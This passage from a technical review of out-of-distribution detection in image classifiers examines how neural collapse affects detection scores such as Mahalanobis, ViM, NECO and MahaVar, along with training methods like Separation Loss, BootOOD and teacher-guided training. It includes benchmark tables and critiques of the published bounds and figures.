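so only the last term varies between classes. Its values average to zero, and in a simplex frame the sum of the squares (ĥ·μ_c)² is proportional to the squared length of the class part of ĥ. Working out the constants gives

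Var_c = 4R²ρ / (C−1), with ρ = ‖Pĥ‖²,

where P now projects onto the class subspace. The quantity ρ is the square of the centred NECO ratio, so in this idealised setting MahaVar adds a NECO-type term to a distance score.

Kim and Yoon prove that ID inputs then have at least as high a variance as any OOD input, provided the within-class spread of ID features stays inside the class subspace. This is a strong condition, since Xu and Liu found that the spread outside the class subspace can keep growing during training. Kim and Yoon treat it as an ideal limit and check only that ρ is higher on average for ID inputs, which held in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with d ≥ C.

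The variance is a poor score by itself, with an average AUROC of 59.9% over three ImageNet networks. One reason may be that ImageNet's thousand classes leave little residual space. A random direction in the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 has 49% of its squared length in the class subspace. For Swin-B, which has 1,024 dimensions, the share is 98%, so ρ can hardly separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Yet adding the variance improved the AUROC by 1.2 points on both ResNet-50 and Swin-B. The gain for Swin-B probably comes from something other than the class subspace, such as departures from an exact simplex frame. On ViT-B, which has fewer dimensions than classes, the gain was 0.3 points.

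The theory also requires centring the features, but the practical score omits it. Centring made little difference on the transformers. On the ResNet-50, whose global mean has a length of 21.5, it lowered AUROC from 88.2% to 85.3% for MahaVar and from 87.1% to 78.7% for Mahalanobis++.

### One example, scored eight ways

Suppose a network has ten classes, a global mean at the origin and class means of length 10. Each feature below is given as a pair of numbers, the lengths of its class part and its residual part. The class part points exactly at one class mean. If its length is a, the logit of that class is a and the other nine logits are −a/9. ViM's α is 10, which makes the ID input's virtual logit equal to its largest logit.

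| Score | ID (10, 1) | A (2, 3) | B (2, 0.2) | C (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99.99% | 51% | 51% | 99.99% |
| Energy | 10.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| Distance to nearest class mean | 1.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Same distance, features scaled to length 1 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Residual length | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Probability of ViM's extra class | 50% | 100% | 34% | 50% |
| NECO ratio | 0.995 | 0.555 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
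| NECO ratio × largest logit | 9.95 | 1.11 | 1.99 | 9.95 |

The distances, the residual length and ViM's probability are higher for unfamiliar inputs, and the other scores are lower.

Every score in the table separates A from the ID input. Input B is the ID feature shrunk to a fifth of its length, so the scores that first scale features to length 1 (KNN, Mahalanobis++, MahaVar, the NECO ratio and the cosine in NCI) give B and the ID input the same value. The residual length makes B look more familiar than the ID input, and so does ViM, because its virtual logit and the real logits shrink together. Energy detects B because it falls as the feature gets shorter. The norm term in NCI and the largest logit in the transformer version of NECO also fall, and the unscaled distance to the nearest class mean grows.

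MSP and energy do well here only because A and B both have short class parts. An input at (10, 10) would have the same softmax probabilities and energy as the ID input, but its NECO ratio would be 0.71 and its virtual logit 100. Every score gives input C, which lies inside a class cluster, the same value as the ID input.

### How the scores compare

Kim and Yoon tested the scores on the OpenOOD v1.5 datasets. The table gives the AUROC averaged over six OOD datasets for CIFAR and five for ImageNet. SCALE multiplies each feature vector by a factor that depends on its largest activations, then computes the energy. The NCI row includes the norm term.

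| Score | CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Swin-B | ImageNet, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 78.7% | 81.6% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| Energy | 90.1% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 64.3% | 72.4% |
| SCALE | 86.6% | 81.4% | 90.4% | 63.6% | 68.6% |
| KNN | 91.8% | 78.4% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1% | 66.9% | 66.5% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8% | 82.8% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
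| ViM | 90.1% | 79.2% | 84.3% | 87.1% | 86.4% |
| NCI | 90.4% | 81.4% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 82.9% |
| MahaVar | 91.1% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

MahaVar's FPR@95 was 45.6% on CIFAR10, 68.0% on CIFAR100, and 41.3%, 44.5% and 48.5% on the three ImageNet networks, in the order of the table.

The ranking depends more on the network than on the age of the score. SCALE is best on the ResNet-50 and worst on both transformers. The plain Mahalanobis score fails on the ResNet-50 but beats ViM on ViT-B. ViM, from 2022, is still competitive on transformers but beats MSP by less than half a point on the two CIFAR datasets. MahaVar is the most consistent of the group, but it has failures that don't show in its average. On CIFAR10, its variance term raised the FPR@95 for house numbers from 60.2% to 83.9%.

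In the 2025 version of their paper, Liu and Qin compared NECO with four other scores. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, KNN reached 92.2%, ViM 91.9%, NCI 90.5%, NECO 90.0% and SCALE 86.0%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SCALE reached 90.3%, NCI 88.6%, NECO 85.9%, ViM 84.4% and KNN 82.6%. Ben Ammar and colleagues had reported that NECO beat ViM on CIFAR10, but they used different networks and OOD datasets.

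Each of these comparisons comes from people proposing a competing score, and the set-ups differ. Kim and Yoon tuned α on OOD images from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images, and acknowledge that such data are rarely available in practice. They also gave KNN only 1% of the training features, or about five images per class on CIFAR100.

FPR@95 varies especially widely between papers. For ViM on CIFAR10 with a ResNet-18, it is 31.7% in Liu and Qin's table and 57.5% in Kim and Yoon's, and even for MSP it is 37.2% in one and 51.3% in the other. The AUROC figures agree much better, to within two points for ViM and a tenth of a point for MSP.

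### Training with outliers: Separation Loss

Post-hoc scores use the features of an already trained network. The alternative is to train the network so that OOD inputs produce recognisable features. Outlier exposure fine-tunes the classifier on auxiliary OOD images, pushing their softmax probabilities towards 1/C for each of the C classes.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a loss that acts on the features of those images directly. With features and weights scaled to length 1,

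L_sep = (1/C) Σ_c |ĥ·ŵ_c|.

The loss is zero when the feature is perpendicular to every weight vector and so lies in the residual subspace. A second loss pulls each ID feature towards the weight vector of its class. Training starts with cross-entropy alone so that collapse can develop, and fine-tuning then adds the new losses.

In a collapsed network, outlier exposure has nearly the same goal. Uniform probabilities require equal logits, and if the weight vectors sum to zero and there are no biases, equal logits must all be zero. But a feature can also reach near-zero logits by becoming very short, without changing direction. L_sep does not depend on length, so it can fall only if the direction changes.

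The average cosine between an unseen OOD feature and the weight vector of its predicted class was 0.47 in an ordinary network, 0.32 after outlier exposure and close to zero after the new losses were added. The average distance of OOD features from the span of the weight vectors rose from 0.32 to 0.83 with outlier exposure, and only to 0.86 with the new losses.

Wu and colleagues used 300,000 images as auxiliary data for the CIFAR experiments and a subset of a larger version of ImageNet for the ImageNet experiments. The table compares average results on the test datasets, which differ from the auxiliary data.

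| Training data | Network | FPR@95, outlier exposure | FPR@95, with new losses | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, with new losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | WideResNet-40-2 | 3.4% | 2.5% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR100 | WideResNet-40-2 | 37.8% | 29.5% | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 56.7% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 56.9% | 84.9% | 85.1% |

Most of the improvement over an ordinary classifier comes from the auxiliary images; on CIFAR100, MSP on a network trained without them had an FPR@95 of 79.1%. The new losses help most on CIFAR100, where nearly all of their gain depends on L_sep. Adding only the loss on ID features raised the FPR@95 from 37.8% to 39.9%, adding only L_sep lowered it to 33.3%, and using both gave 29.5%. The method needs spare dimensions, and on a network with only 64 feature dimensions for CIFAR100's 100 classes, the FPR@95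 fell only from 46.4% to 44.3%.

At test time, Wu and colleagues add the average of |ĥ·ŵ_c| over all classes to MSP. For a perfectly collapsed ID feature, this average is 2/C, or 0.2 with ten classes and 0.002 with a thousand. The extra term is therefore tiny when there are many classes, and adding it improved MSP's results only slightly on the benchmarks where they tested both scores.

### Training with synthetic outliers: BootOOD

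Collecting auxiliary OOD images has an obvious weakness, because they may not resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive in use. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, make artificial OOD features from the training data instead. They train the classifier until collapse sets in, then mix the features of two images from different classes:

h_mix = λh_i + (1−λ)h_j, with λ between 0 and 1.

The mixture of two centred class means in a simplex frame is shorter than either. If the means have length m and meet at an angle θ, the squared length of the mixture is

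m² [1 − 2λ(1−λ)(1 − cos θ)].

For ten classes and λ = 1/2, this gives a length of 0.67m. Wang and colleagues argue that near-OOD inputs fall between classes in this way, so requiring their features to be perpendicular to all the classes would be too strict. During further training, a small auxiliary network assigns each mixed feature to one of several distances from the global mean, all smaller than the typical ID distance. A weaker penalty also discourages alignment with the classifier weights. Detection at test time uses a standard post-hoc score, without the auxiliary network.

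The published algorithm rescales each mixed feature to length 1 before applying these losses. That removes the shortening in the formula above, so the formula does not explain why the method works.

Wang and colleagues report near-OOD results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three seeds. They used a different score for each dataset:

| Training data | Score used | AUROC | FPR@95 | AUROC of feature length |
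|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | feature length | 92.4% | 31.3% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR100 | softmax entropy | 83.1% | 51.0% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 84.2% | 53.0% | 74.8% |

Feature length did worse than chance as a score on CIFAR100, even though the method is meant to make OOD features shorter. This means that OOD features tended to be longer than ID features, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own plot for that dataset, where ID features are mostly longer, with little overlap. It is also unclear how Wang and colleagues chose the score. They say that they used validation data with only ID inputs, which cannot show how well a score detects OOD inputs unless the mixed features stood in for them.

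The detection gains are moderate. On CIFAR100, the largest logit was the best post-hoc baseline in their table, at 81.6%. On CIFAR10, NECO reached 91.5% on an ordinary network, and Ding and colleagues' ELogitNorm reached 92.9% on the same near-OOD task without synthetic outliers. NECO did badly on the harder datasets. On CIFAR100, its area under the precision-recall curve, another threshold-free measure, was 50.9%, against 82% to 84% for the other post-hoc scores.

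Separation Loss also did worse than BootOOD, but Wang and colleagues list it among the methods trained without real outliers. If they ran it without the auxiliary images it was designed for, the comparison understates its performance. In ablations on CIFAR100, removing the distance-based losses lowered BootOOD's AUROC by 4.2%, and removing the alignment penalty lowered it by 0.7%. BootOOD's accuracy on the original classes was 78.9% on CIFAR100, compared with 77.2% for the ordinary classifier. On the other two datasets, the difference was less than a quarter of a percentage point.

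## Classifiers trained on a single kind of image

Most of the detection results so far come from classifiers trained on varied photographs, such as those in CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Many classifiers in practical use handle a much narrower range of images, such as microscope slides of colon tissue or satellite tiles. Because all their classes share one source, a detector should flag both new classes from that source, such as a tissue type missing from the training set (near OOD), and images from other sources, such as photographs of house numbers (far OOD).

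Standard scores often fail at the second job, even though it looks trivial. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on colon tissue images and found that the energy score had an FPR@95 of 71% on far-OOD images, where chance is 95%. They attribute such failures to what they call domain-sensitivity collapse, in which training on one source concentrates the features in the class subspace and removes the directions along which they would vary with the source.

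### Why the features lose the source

Stain colour, sharpness and sensor noise may mark an image as a tissue slide, but they say nothing about which tissue it shows. The appendix to the paper by Yang and colleagues illustrates the consequence with a linear model of two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input is

x = y·a + s,

where a is the direction that separates the classes and s is everything else about the image, independent of the label. The features are z = Ax, and a weight vector w turns them into a score. Training minimises

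E[log(1 + exp(−y wᵀAx))] + (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖A‖²).

The loss depends on A and w only through u = Aᵀw, because wᵀAx = u·x. Suppose the classes are balanced and s is perpendicular to a. The margin of an example is then

y(u·x) = u·a + y(u·s).

The second term averages to zero, and since the loss is convex, fluctuations around that average can only raise the average loss. Any part of u perpendicular to a therefore increases the penalty without lowering the loss, so the best u is a multiple of a. The A that produces this u with the smallest penalty has rank one, with every row parallel to a. If an unfamiliar input differs from a training image by a shift δ perpendicular to a, then Aδ = 0 and the two have the same feature, so any score computed from the feature is the same for both.

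Weight decay is partly responsible for this. The gradient of the cross-entropy changes the rows of A only along directions present in the training inputs, so without weight decay A would keep its initial sensitivity to every other direction. Weight decay shrinks that sensitivity at every step.

Yang and colleagues require only that s be independent of the label. This is not quite enough, because if brightness shifts both the class signal and the background, a network can use the background to correct for brightness. The best A then keeps a direction that carries no label information by itself, so real networks may retain more than the linear model suggests.

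### Eight narrow datasets

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-source datasets, four of which appeared in the earlier table of effective ranks. For each dataset, they held out about a third of the classes as near-OOD data and repeated the experiment with five different choices of held-out classes. The far-OOD data consisted of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, Tiny ImageNet and chest X-rays.

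| Dataset | Training images | Effective rank divided by C | Within-class share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 46,650 | 0.86 | 0.9% |
| Clothing | 31,500 | 0.88 | 2.8% |
| Food | 50,250 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| Kidney tissue | 108,060 | 1.06 | 7.2% |
| Yoga poses | 2,307 | 1.13 | 65.1% |
| Satellite tiles | 14,625 | 1.15 | 6.5% |
| Garbage | 2,310 | 13.2 | 77.2% |
| Rocks | 1,245 | 61.6 | 89.5% |

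They classify the first six as severely collapsed and use garbage and rocks as controls. They argue that the controls differ because images within a garbage or rock class vary too much for the network to merge them without losing cues it needs for classification.

Training length is another possible explanation. The three datasets with the most within-class variance are also the three smallest, and every network trained for 300 epochs with 256 images per step. That gives about 55,000 steps on colon tissue but only about 1,500 on rocks. The networks used a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve. With these settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights in an unused direction about a millionfold on colon tissue, but only by about a third on rocks. The controls may not have trained for long enough, and the experiment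 cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues define FPR@95 with the OOD inputs as the positive group, but they also follow the OpenOOD protocol, which treats the ID inputs as positive. Their detection figures are therefore best compared with one another and not with those in earlier tables.

### What fine-tuning does to a pretrained network

All eight ResNets started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining on varied images did not protect them. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a single source lowers the effective rank and tends to raise FPR@95, even when the model starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a very diverse image collection. They do not report how much the rank falls.

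Their detection results are an indirect measure. With the Mahalanobis score on frozen DINOv2 features, the average FPR@95 on far-OOD images was 1.09%. After fine-tuning, it was 22.30% with the same architecture and score. Fine-tuning lowered FPR@95 on near-OOD images from 81.21% to 68.30%, because the frozen features separate sources well but not the classes within one source.

The damage varied widely between datasets. After fine-tuning, far-OOD FPR@95 stayed below 0.2% on both tissue datasets but reached 37% on food, 48% on yoga poses and 60% on rocks. The food, yoga and rock datasets contain ordinary photographs, as do most of the far-OOD sets, so they are harder to tell apart once the general-purpose features are lost.

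The initial weights should also affect how much fine-tuning changes pretrained features. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed diagonal linear networks, in which each input dimension passes through its own pair of weights. Depending on the scale of these weights, fine-tuning either leaves the hidden features almost fixed and uses them to fit the new task (the lazy regime) or reshapes them around the few dimensions the task needs (the rich regime). A large newly initialised output layer pushes the network towards the lazy regime. A smaller initial scale in the earlier layers lets the network both reuse and refine what it learned in pretraining.

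The initialisation also affected generalisation in their ResNets trained on CIFAR100 and SVHN. However, their theory does not include weight decay, which erases unused directions in the linear model above.

### A bound on nearest-neighbour distances

Yang and colleagues also try to prove that distance scores must fail on collapsed features. Let ε measure how much ID and OOD features differ along the strongest directions of the training features, and let τ² be an upper limit on the average squared length of the residual part. Their theorem for the k-nearest-neighbour score S implies

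W(S_ID, S_OOD) ≤ ε + 4τ².

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one group's scores must shift to match the other's. If ε and τ are both small, the two groups get nearly the same scores. The proof works because moving a feature a short way changes its distance to any training feature only slightly, so dropping short residual parts has little effect.

The theorem as stated limits the residual only for ID features, but the proof requires the same limit for OOD features. Suppose every ID feature equals its class mean, and an OOD feature has the same class part plus a residual of length 1. Then ε and τ are zero and the bound implies that the scores are identical, although the OOD feature is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbours.

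The term 4τ² is also too small, because it comes from a lemma about squared distances, while the score uses unsquared distances. If the OOD residual in the example has length 0.1 and τ is 0.1, the nearest-neighbour distance is 0.1, but the bound is only 0.04. A corrected bound would grow in proportion to τ.

The measurements suggest that the residual does help distinguish OOD features from ID features. OOD features had a longer average residual in 38 of the 40 combinations of dataset and held-out classes. This is consistent with the corrected bound, since both residuals could be short. Yang and colleagues do not report the lengths. Even a short residual can be a strong signal for a score that measures it relative to the training spread, as Mahalanobis does.

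They argue that the Mahalanobis distance fails too, because software adds a small constant κ to each variance, which limits the residual's contribution to about τ²/κ. That limit is small only if κ is not much smaller than τ². With τ² = 0.01 and κ = 0.0001, the residual could still add about 100 to the score.

On far-OOD data, the Mahalanobis score had a lower FPR@95 than the energy score on all eight datasets, averaging 25.55% against 52.69%. The largest gap was on kidney tissue, at 3.7% against 79.2%. The Mahalanobis score averaged about 20% on the six severely collapsed datasets and 31% on the two controls, whereas one would expect a higher rate on the collapsed datasets if collapse made the method fail.

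The argument is stronger for energy and MSP, which do not depend on the residual once the classifier weights lie in the class subspace. Much of the failure on far-OOD images therefore seems to come from scores that leave out a signal still present in the features.

### The argument from information theory

The group had first explained these failures in a different way. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, split each input into class features x_y and domain features x_d, which mark the source, and assumed that the two are independent. They modelled training as an information bottleneck, which minimises

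I(x; z) − β·I(z; y).

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another. The loss rewards features z for information about the label y and penalizes them for all information about the input.

Among features that keep all the label information, the second term is constant, so the best z contains the least information. Information about x_d would add to this amount without helping to predict y, so I(x_d; z) = 0 at the optimum.

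Cross-entropy does not penalise stored information, so the theorem describes an idealised learner. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the training distribution, in which every image comes from one source. Features that ignore x_d over its training range may still respond strongly to a value far outside that range. The theorem therefore does not imply that house numbers and tissue slides have the same features.

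For incomplete compression the paper turns to Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a variable from partial information. For a test set with equal numbers of images from inside and outside the source, it says that

H(e) ≥ 1 − I,

where e is the detector's error rate, H(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1−e)·log₂(1−e), and I is the information, in bits, that the features hold about which group an image belongs to. Good detection thus proves that the information is present. Poor detection proves nothing, since the score may be wasting it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that possibility.

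Their own results show this. On ten of their eleven datasets (they left out rocks as an outlier), fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks had an average far-OOD FPR@95 of 41.4% with energy and 16.2% with Mahalanobis. Averaging these with the 5% error rate on in-distribution images gives 23% and 11%. Separating the two sources completely takes 1 bit of information. By Fano's inequality, the energy result shows only that the features hold at least 0.2 bits, while the Mahalanobis result on the same features raises that minimum to 0.5 bits.

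MSP still often failed to detect unfamiliar images. On satellite tiles, it was better at spotting new kinds of land use (FPR@95 of 41.3%) than images from other sources (49.8%). On colon tissue, it did no better than chance at spotting pictures of textures, with an FPR@95 of 96.1%.

As a remedy, they proposed a domain filter in 2025 that uses a frozen DINOv2 network alongside the classifier. The filter applies the KNN score with k = 50 to the DINOv2 features and rejects an image if its distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training set. The remaining images then get an ordinary score computed from the classifier's own features. With a nearest-neighbour score in this second stage, far-OOD FPR@95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5%, and near-OOD detection hardly changed.

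The filter's performance depends on its threshold. The rock dataset includes a marble countertop among its marble samples, and outliers like that pushed the threshold so high that far-OOD FPR@95 was still 52.5%. Lowering the cutoff to the 98th percentile reduced this to 27.9% but rejected more genuine rocks.

### Teacher-guided training

The 2026 paper tries to build the missing sensitivity into the classifier itself, so that no second network has to run after training. Teacher-guided training uses DINOv2 as a frozen teacher. For each training image, let u be the teacher's feature vector, let μ be the average of u over the training set, and let P_cls be the projection onto the span of the teacher's centred class means. The target is

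u_dom = (I − P_cls)(u − μ),

which is what remains of the teacher's features after removing the differences between classes. A small auxiliary network g with two layers tries to predict this target from the classifier's features z, and the loss becomes

cross-entropy + λ · (1 − cos(g(z), u_dom)),

with λ = 1 in the main experiments. To predict the target, z must keep directions that cross-entropy alone would let go. After training, Yang and colleagues discard the teacher and the auxiliary network.

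Subtracting μ removes from the target anything that all training images share, including a constant mark of their source. The classifier therefore learns to represent how slides of one class differ from those of another, not what all tissue slides have in common. Far-OOD images become easier to detect only to the extent that they stand out along the directions that separate the classes.

The table gives the average FPR@95 over the eight datasets for ResNet-50, before and after adding the teacher.

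| Score | Far OOD, ordinary | Far OOD, with teacher | Near OOD, ordinary | Near OOD, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| KNN | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| NCI | 44.77% | 28.14% | 76.48% | 71.26% |
| MSP | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |
| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 73.92% | 67.48% |

Every score improved on both tasks, though near-OOD detection remained poor. The figures in the paper's text for KNN with the teacher (20.06%) and for the drop with energy (8.93 points) don't match its table. The discrepancy is larger for Mahalanobis. Its separate results for the eight datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after on far-OOD data, and 68.4% and 63.2% on near-OOD data, which are gains of about 7 and 5 points rather than 12 and 11.

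Yang and colleagues also say that detection improves in proportion to the gain in effective rank. The results for individual datasets don't support that, at least for Mahalanobis:

| Dataset | Effective rank, ordinary | Effective rank, with teacher | Far-OOD FPR@95, ordinary | Far-OOD FPR@95, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 5.2 | 12.1 | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Kidney tissue | 5.3 | 9.9 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
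| Clothing | 6.2 | 18.0 | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Satellite tiles | 8.1 | 15.9 | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Food | 65.3 | 117.1 | 52.2% | 35.2% |
| Yoga poses | 4.5 | 47.0 | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Garbage | 79.0 | 64.9 | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Rocks | 307.9 | 389.3 | 46.5% | 33.9% |

Seven extra dimensions on colon tissue improved detection about as much as 81 did on rocks, while 42 on yoga poses didn't improve it at all. On garbage, the rank fell and detection got worse, although the paper's text reports a higher rank in 39 of 40 runs. Some of this is noise, because the standard deviation over the five choices of held-out classes was 27 points for yoga poses and 34 for garbage. The direction of the extra variance probably matters more than its amount.

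Classification accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks and from 52.9% to 57.8% on food, but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses.

The method helped much less when the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2, where Mahalanobis went from 22.30% to 21.46% on far-OOD data. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher adds little when the student starts from the same weights. But this student's initial features gave 1.09%, and an auxiliary loss that protected them should have kept most of that advantage. The missing source mark in the target would explain why this loss did not.

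The older domain filter, by contrast, keeps the frozen features whole. On the eight datasets that both papers use, the filter followed by a nearest-neighbour score had an average far-OOD FPR@95 of 9.0%, and it beat teacher-guided training with Mahalanobis on every dataset except rocks. It requires one extra pass through DINOv2 for each new image, though the version used was fairly small.

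## Does stronger collapse improve detection?

Tight clusters should make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, because a detector can then accept familiar images while covering less of the feature space. In nine dimensions, halving the radius around each class mean shrinks the accepted volume by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. This assumes that the features of new images from familiar classes contract along with the training features and that those of unfamiliar inputs stay outside the clusters. Neither is guaranteed, since test features scatter more than training features and some unfamiliar inputs land inside a cluster. Experiments have given conflicting results.

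### Faster collapse through normalised features

In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Haas, Yolland and Rabus changed only the input to a standard classifier's linear layer, from h to h/‖h‖, so the network can separate classes only by direction. The figures below come from the first version, circulated in 2022 as *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

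For each setting, they trained 15 networks on CIFAR10 from different random starts. The score was the class density that Mukhoti and colleagues used. The table gives the mean AUROC. Short training means 60 epochs for the ResNet-18 and 100 for the ResNet-50.

| Network | OOD data | Ordinary, 350 epochs | Ordinary, short | Normalised, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 91.5% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
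| ResNet-18 | CIFAR100 | 87.5% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 89.4% | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-50 | SVHN | 95.5% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR100 | 87.1% | 83.7% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet | 89.4% | 88.0% | 91.5% |

After 60 epochs, normalisation had lowered the ResNet-18's NC1 from 2.69 to 0.17. The detection gains over equally short ordinary training are mostly large, but those ordinary networks were undertrained, with an accuracy of 89.8% against 92.7%. Compared with the 350-epoch networks, which is fairer, normalisation gained between 0.6 and 2.3 points in five cases and lost one point in the sixth. It also made results more consistent. The worst of the 15 ordinary ResNet-50s reached 81.7% on CIFAR100, while the worst normalised one reached 89.2%.

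To link these gains to collapse, Haas and colleagues followed the 15 ordinary ResNet-18s through training. AUROC rose as the angles between class means approached those of a simplex frame, and its correlation with the deviation from those angles was −0.89. But almost everything about a network improves early in training, and the correlation disappeared between epochs 150 and 350.

In a second, more direct experiment, Haas and colleagues took the same networks at epoch 50 and continued training them with the sum of the collapse measures as the loss, without cross-entropy. After two epochs AUROC had risen by 3.8 points on average, against 0.8 points for a control group that kept cross-entropy. The control group gained at most 1.7 points over 20 epochs. This is the best evidence that pushing a network towards collapse can improve detection. But detection got worse again in nearly all the networks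 after about five epochs, while their collapse measures stayed far below those of the control group. They concluded that more collapse is not always better.

### A gain that does not need collapse

The same three researchers later gave a different account of why normalisation helps, in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023). They again trained with normalised features, but scored each input by the length of its feature before normalisation, treating inputs with short features as unfamiliar.

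If the loss depends only on the direction of the feature h, its gradient with respect to h is perpendicular to h. A perpendicular step always lengthens a vector, so a feature of length 10 that moves by 1 ends up with length √101 ≈ 10.05. Features that move more during training therefore become longer. Haas and colleagues checked this by grouping CIFAR10 training images by final feature length, and found that the longest features had moved most between epochs. They suggest that common visual patterns receive more updates, which would make length a sign of familiarity.

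Without normalisation, a ResNet-18 trained for 350 epochs produced features of roughly the same average length for CIFAR10 images, house numbers, scrambled images and pure noise. This has been attributed to collapse, since NC2 requires class means of equal length. But NC2 does not cover noise images, so applying it to them is a conjecture, and it fits poorly with the shortening of features that Kang and colleagues measured in other networks.

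With feature length as the score, normalisation raised the ResNet-18's AUROC from 77.8% to 97.4% on SVHN and from 81.0% to 88.7% on CIFAR100. Haas and colleagues state that collapse "is not necessary" for the method. They argue that the equal feature lengths that come with collapse harm this score.

The gain also depends on the training data. With the same architecture trained on Tiny ImageNet, detection of house numbers improved from 65.7% to 85.4%, but detection of CIFAR100 images fell from 63.5% to 62.0%. Accuracy on the training classes dropped from 46.5% to 39.9%.

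### One network with a collapsed and an uncollapsed layer

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, make the strongest claim that collapse improves detection. They trained a VGG17 on ImageNet-100 and measured NC1, detection error and transfer error at each layer. Detection error is the FPR@95 of the energy score, and transfer error is the error of a linear probe trained on the OOD dataset's own classes. Across four OOD datasets, with the errors rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each, NC1 correlated at 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. A low NC1 means strong collapse, so more collapsed layers tended to detect OOD data better and transfer worse.

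They concluded that no single layer works well for both transfer and detection, so they built a network with a separate layer for each. The encoder, the ordinary backbone, supplies features for transfer, and a projector on top of it supplies features for the classifier and for detection.

To keep the encoder from collapsing, they add a term based on differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a continuous distribution is. For a one-dimensional Gaussian it equals log σ plus a constant, so it falls without limit as σ shrinks. The entropy of a mixture of C classes is at most the average entropy of the classes plus log C. If every class shrinks to a point, the entropy of the whole feature distribution therefore goes to minus infinity, and a loss that rewards entropy prevents this. They estimate entropy from the distance between each feature, scaled to length 1, and its nearest neighbour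 in the batch of N images:

L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖ĥ_n − ĥ_i‖.

Halving all these distances raises L_reg by log 2 ≈ 0.69, which adds 0.035 to the total loss at their weight of 0.05. In a batch of 512 images from 100 classes, each image has about four others of its own class, so the term mostly pushes images of the same class apart. Entropy also diverges when features flatten onto a few dimensions without gathering at points, so the term opposes dimensional collapse as well as NC1.

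In a small test with ten ImageNet classes, raising the term's weight from 0 to 1 lowered the average transfer error from 77.8% to 65.0% but raised the error on the training classes from 9.2% to 12.8%. Harun and colleagues also report that, without the term, the effective rank fell to about the number of classes. But a table in their paper lists an effective rank of 2,212 without the term, which exceeds the 512 dimensions they give for the encoder's output, so the size of the effect on rank is unclear.

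They also replaced the encoder's batch normalisation with group normalisation and standardised its weights. Batch normalisation rescales activations with statistics from the whole batch, while group normalisation uses statistics from groups of channels within one image. These changes raised the encoder's NC1 from 1.40 to 2.18 and cut its transfer error from 52.0% to 41.9%.

The projector's two layers widen the features from 512 to 2,048 dimensions and then reduce them to 512. Harun and colleagues set the weights to simplex frames, froze them and scaled the output to length 1. The vectors in these frames correspond to the layers' dimensions, not to the 100 classes, so freezing the weights does not by itself bring a class's features together, which still depends on training the encoder.

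The table compares the two layers, with errors averaged over eight OOD datasets. In each pair the encoder comes first and the projector second.

| Network | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.175 / 0.393 | 87.62% / 65.10% | 41.85% / 66.36% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.762 / 0.341 | 86.17% / 69.70% | 47.72% / 63.08% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.737 / 0.252 | 85.06% / 70.52% | 50.65% / 61.60% |
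| ViT-Tiny | 5.769 / 2.748 | 90.89% / 83.16% | 52.63% / 63.53% |
| ViT-Small | 1.610 / 0.822 | 91.37% / 82.14% | 51.05% / 62.61% |

The pattern holds in all five networks. In each one, the projector is more collapsed, detects better and transfers worse.

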